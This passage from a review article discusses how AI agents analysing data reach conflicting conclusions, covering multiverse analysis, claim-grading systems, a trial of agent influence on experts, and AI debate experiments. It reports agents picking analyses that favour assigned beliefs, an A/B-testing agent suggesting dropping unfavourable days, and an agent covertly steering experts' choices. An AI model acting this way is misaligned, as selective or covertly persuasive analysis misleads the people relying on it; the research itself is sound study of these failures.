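These conclusions, which Fa and Culjak call conflicting, conflict less when the estimates are in the same units. The paper gives Agent A's estimate per 10 nmol/L and Agent B's per 1 nmol/L. After conversion, Agent B's interval is more than twice as wide as Agent A's and includes Agent A's estimate. Agent B found no link, but its analysis was too imprecise to rule out the one Agent A reported. That link is also tiny, since even 50 nmol/L more vitamin D goes with a score only about 0.2 points lower.

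Much of the disagreement came from the prompts, which told Agent B to ignore the survey design, narrow the sample and adjust for very little. They also told each agent to try one more defensible analysis if the first gave a result in the wrong direction, and to report both. The demonstration therefore shows that ordinary choices can change a conclusion, but not how readily an agent would find those choices by itself.

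*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology, and let them choose their own analyses. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. After exploring, they tended to pick a final analysis that fitted the belief they had started with.

This is a problem for grounded critics. A critic and a defender also start with assigned positions, so if each runs its own analysis, each may find a genuine result that favors its side. Requiring evidence keeps an agent from inventing an objection, but the agent can still choose the one analysis out of twenty that supports its position.

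Users can push an agent the same way. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Some staff asked whether the new version had a significant effect in "any 7-day period". In several sessions, the agent suggested dropping the days with unfavourable readings. The remedy was an audit that lets staff explore the data freely when debugging but requires launch decisions to use measures, success criteria and a duration fixed in advance.

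A precise question may also help. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) varied the framing of a medical question while keeping the data the same. One version of the prompt asked for the total causal effect of an exposure on disease, to steer the agent away from adjusting for anything that happened after the exposure. The paper concludes that framing may matter less when the user knows the right analysis and signals it clearly. For phone use and depression, asking for the total effect would settle whether to adjust for sleep, because any harm that phones do by disturbing sleep is part of the total.

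### Trying to break the claim first

Fa and Culjak want every non-experimental claim made with an agent's help to come with the best available attempt to refute it. Journals would ask for data and working code, and reviewers would send their own agents to try to break the main claim. The claim would count as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion, until an experiment confirmed it.

Fa and Culjak want experiments because reanalyzing the same survey cannot test the causal assumptions behind a conclusion. If researchers gave vitamin D tablets to people chosen at random, vitamin D would no longer be correlated with time spent outdoors, diet or general health. Even then, Fa and Culjak would want replication.

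Many questions do not allow an experiment. Researchers cannot assign people to twenty years of night shifts, and governments rarely set minimum wages at random. Fa and Culjak accept that most agents' work in biology will remain observational in the near term, and they expect the problem to ease as agents gain control of automated laboratories. But a laboratory cannot vary the working hours of a population. If their rule applied to these questions, sound findings would remain hypotheses indefinitely, and doctors and governments would still have to act on them.

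But their argument requires new information that can distinguish between explanations, and an experiment is only one way to get it. Adding a question about working hours to the next survey would test the shift-work explanation in a way that reanalyzing the old survey could not.

A different weakness of demanding refutation attempts is that someone must decide which ones count. Agent B's analysis is what an agent might produce if told to break Agent A's claim. It used real data and common analytic choices, and the link disappeared. If a judge accepted every nonsignificant reanalysis as a refutation, a determined critic could get almost any modest finding rejected, because shrinking the sample is usually enough to lose significance.

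### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options at each decision, runs the combinations and reports all the results, rather than choosing a convenient one. In the vitamin D case, using or omitting the weights, keeping all adults or a narrower group, and adjusting fully or minimally would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 analyses. Agents A and B ran two that differ in all three choices. Running the other six would show which choice made their conclusions differ.

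Large groups of researchers rarely analyse the same data independently because it takes so much work. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, by Ruijiang Gao and Steven Chong Xiao of the University of Texas at Dallas, cites a finance study that used 343 researchers and 27 person-years of work. Gao and Xiao ran a similar study with 150 Claude agents for $1,558. Each agent tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

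Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6%. That choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents' estimates of volume growth.

The agents then received written reviews from other agents. After reading them, 42% changed a measure, but the spread of estimates barely changed, because agents were no more likely to move toward the middle than away from it. Next, all the agents read the five highest-rated reports. The spread fell by 80 to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, but largely because they copied what they had read. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Criticism can remove errors, but these agents were choosing between two legitimate measures.

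Gao and Xiao therefore built a system in which agents map the choices instead of trying to agree on one.

| Agent | Task | What must be true before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Recomputes the published estimates | The results match the published ones |
| Brainstorming | Lists the options at every decision, each tied to a variable or file in the data | |
| Validation | Rates each option valid, questionable or invalid, and names the significance test to use | A script finds a rating for every option and a named test |
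| Implementation | Writes fixed code that runs the chosen combinations | |
| Code review | Compares the code with the list of options and the raw data | No blocking objection remains |
| Commentary and report | Two agents compare the results with what the paper says and write them up | Every number in the report comes from the checked code |

A valid option must make theoretical sense, be statistically sound and not duplicate another. No agent checks its own work, and the validation agent rates the options before anyone has an estimate, so it cannot favour those that produce a particular answer.

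The code reviewer is the closest thing to a critic, and some of its objections were substantive. It caught two mistakes before the researchers read the same files, and either would have given believable results. One agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomization test. In another case, the treatment's real effect leaked into a placebo test that should have been free of it.

### What happened to ten published papers

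Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten observational studies from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper. The agents proposed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Combinations of these options produced 1,755 estimates. Only five of the ten papers were chosen at random, so the results do not show how reliable the journal is.

The table shows five of the papers, which Gao and Xiao kept anonymous. A conclusion "survives" an analysis if the estimate has the same direction as the published one and a p-value below 0.05.

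| Paper | Same direction | Survives | A choice or check that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How to define the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to allow for whole areas receiving the treatment together |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as controls |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| J | 93% | 47% | Whether the "effect" appears before the treatment |

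Paper C has the most common kind of weakness, where the effect keeps its direction but loses statistical significance. Suppose a policy applies to everyone in certain districts. People in one district share schools, employers and weather, so 1,000 people in ten districts provide much less evidence about the policy than 1,000 people assigned to it individually. Paper C's significance test accounted for similarity only within groups smaller than those assigned to treatment. When the test accounted for similarity within the assigned groups, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.150.

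In Paper A, the agents strengthened the evidence for a positive effect but weakened the evidence for its published size. All 216 analyses gave a positive effect, which is more convincing than the few alternatives a paper normally reports. But when the analyses left out control variables that the treatment might itself have changed, the typical effect was about half the published size.

A survival rate is not the probability that a finding is true, because it depends on which options the agents list and counts near-duplicates separately. It can also be high when every analysis has the same bias. In Paper J, 91 analyses supported the conclusion, and 90 of them also found an "effect" before the treatment had begun. In the invented survey, the link between phone use and depression could have a survival rate of 100% if nobody had recorded working hours.

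Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about robustness that their own data contradicted. One said that changing the level of the significance test made no difference, but every main result lost significance when the agents tried it. A defender that quoted such a claim accurately would still mislead the judge. But when authors had explained why they made an important choice, the agents' analysis often supported them.

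The system still depends on a language model to judge which options are defensible. When Gao and Xiao repeated the entire process with GPT-5.6-Sol, its ratings matched the first set on 66% of the 334 options that both models had considered, and the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. For Paper H, the survival rate was 0% in the original assessment and 38% in the repeat, because the models chose different significance tests. For Paper I, the rates were 10% and 46%, because GPT-5.6-Sol never proposed adjusting for a trend that had begun before the treatment.

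These disputes are narrower than whether a finding is true, and they may suit a critic and a defender better. The two could argue over which significance test fits the design before either is shown which test would help its side. Gao and Xiao did not try this. Their pilot gives some reason for caution, since written reviews changed many agents' choices without resolving the disagreement.

### Grades instead of a verdict

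Somebody must still decide what to report given a survival rate of 47%. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system for brain-imaging studies that gives each claim one of six grades: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

For a study planned with the system, a "commitment card" records the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure before any analysis runs. The software seals the card with a digital fingerprint, which makes later changes detectable. After the analysis, a "claim card" records the grade, the scope of the claim and the checks it passed or failed.

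One study of 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without tested the hypothesis that the two groups differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Brain Researcher expanded the study into 480 analyses, which gave 24 distinct comparisons for this hypothesis, and 12 of the 24 supported it. Every comparison that used either of the two ordinary kinds of correlation supported the hypothesis, and none that used the other two measures did. The claim was therefore graded "qualified", with the measure stated as a condition, which a yes-or-no verdict could not have recorded. It would have been graded "rejected" if no identifiable group of analyses had supported it.

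A "blocked" claim is one the system does not count as confirmed. In a study of cocaine use, all five planned associations failed, and a further search through 70 combinations found nothing that survived correction for multiple tests. The system therefore blocked any claim from that search and turned the result into a plan for a new study.

In the schizophrenia study, the automated review also missed a serious error. A coding agent had counted every significant result as support, including those in the wrong direction, which raised the apparent support to nearly 100%. A person found the error by reading the code and outputs, and Chen and colleagues then added a fixed check that each result's direction matches the hypothesis. The same check would have flagged the GLOBEM candidate in CoDaS whose correlation changed sign.

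In controlled tests, seven models using Brain Researcher chose the right tool on the first attempt 93.6% of the time, up from 23.3%. No test measured how often the grades are right.

### Fifty experts and one advocate

Brain Researcher leaves the hardest methodological judgments to the researcher. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption behind such arrangements is that experts still make the decisions that matter when an agent does the work. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomized trial of that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026).

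In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), 50 recruited practitioners of causal inference used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The paper lists the study's five decisions.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences between farms, or compare changes over time |
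| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production, or each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme, or expand it |

Both options were defensible each time. A secret coin flip determined which one the participant's agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, adds that the agent was instructed not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

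On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.069). But the recommendation also depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned leans predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

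When Herdağdelen and colleagues later asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, so a reader of those explanations would have had little reason to suspect that a coin flip had influenced the analysis.

Accepting a colleague's suggestion is reasonable when both options are reasonable, so the 86% is not an error rate. But a person's approval then adds little independent judgment. The trial was also limited to one task, with synthetic data in a field new to the participants, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They had told the agent to take a side, but agents favor some options even without such an instruction. KIberblick describes a comparison in which an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

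Expertise may give some protection. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while working on the same data-science task with an agent. Those who handed more of the work to the agent got further, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output, but they finished less.

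Above all, the trial tested one advocate, not two opposed ones. Participants heard the case for one option, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, which is roughly what a critic and a defender would do together.

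### Judges who hear both sides

Most experiments with two opposed advocates come from AI safety research that followed the 2018 debate proposal. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported an encouraging early result. Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story but could see quotations that software had checked against the text. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy.

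That success depended on the debaters' access to a text the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly in those studies. One study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

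The researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and neither could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. They also tested a setup in which a single adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asked questions.

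| Judge | Set-up | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, combined in a weighted vote | Two debaters | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two debaters | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two debaters | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People benefited from hearing two debaters but not from hearing a single adviser, which supports pairing a critic with a defender. However, they were still wrong 42% of the time after a debate. The percentages fit 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related subtopic instead of the one debated. The judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

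The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse by an amount just short of significance (p = 0.068). AI judges showed no comparable gain in most other settings. Most of the systems in earlier sections use an AI judge, so they rely on the setting where gains are less dependable.

Other experiments are more favourable to AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged 70.1% of factual claims correctly after a debate. AI judges with no special instructions did about as well, and AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also finds that debate helps weaker judges, on questions with verifiable answers. Comparing such studies is risky, though, because Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in a typical debate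 between agents, and papers often leave some unstated.

The wrong side can also be more persuasive. Carro and colleagues had panels of judges discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of varied judges. A judge that consults several copies of one model could therefore abandon a correct decision after discussion.

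Earlier work had found that judges favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time. If the critic always objects first and the defender always replies, that bias would help the defender, whatever the evidence.

The debaters' own beliefs also affect the result, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports. This helps the judge when the model's belief is right. But a critic and a defender that run on the same model probably share most of their beliefs. If the model wrongly considers a finding implausible, the critic will argue more persuasively than the defender, and the judge may reject a true finding.

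### Which statistical disputes these experiments resemble

A dispute over a recorded confounder most closely resembles the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The agents can compare people with the same working hours and quote the result, much as the debaters quoted the story, and the judge can use fixed code to confirm the number. But unlike a story, a dataset can yield hundreds of analyses, so each agent could quote a real result that suits its side. A judge who also saw the full multiverse would know whether a quoted result was typical or one of a few exceptions.

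If nobody recorded working hours, the dispute is closer to the debates that Carro and colleagues ran without a hidden text. Their results suggest that the judge will do better after hearing both sides than after hearing one, but will still often be wrong.

The vitamin D dispute differs from these experiments, which each had a correct answer for the judge to find. When two analyses are both defensible, the judge should give a grade such as "qualified" and state the conditions, rather than choose a winner, because this describes the evidence better.

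Anthropic's trial is the best match for such disputes because it involved trained analysts and choices with no single right answer. Repeating it with two agents arguing for opposite options would test the critic and defender arrangement more directly than any experiment so far. Researchers could randomly vary which agent spoke last and which model argued each side. If the speaking order or the choice of models changed the analysts' choices about as much as the coin flip did, the second advocate would have added little protection.
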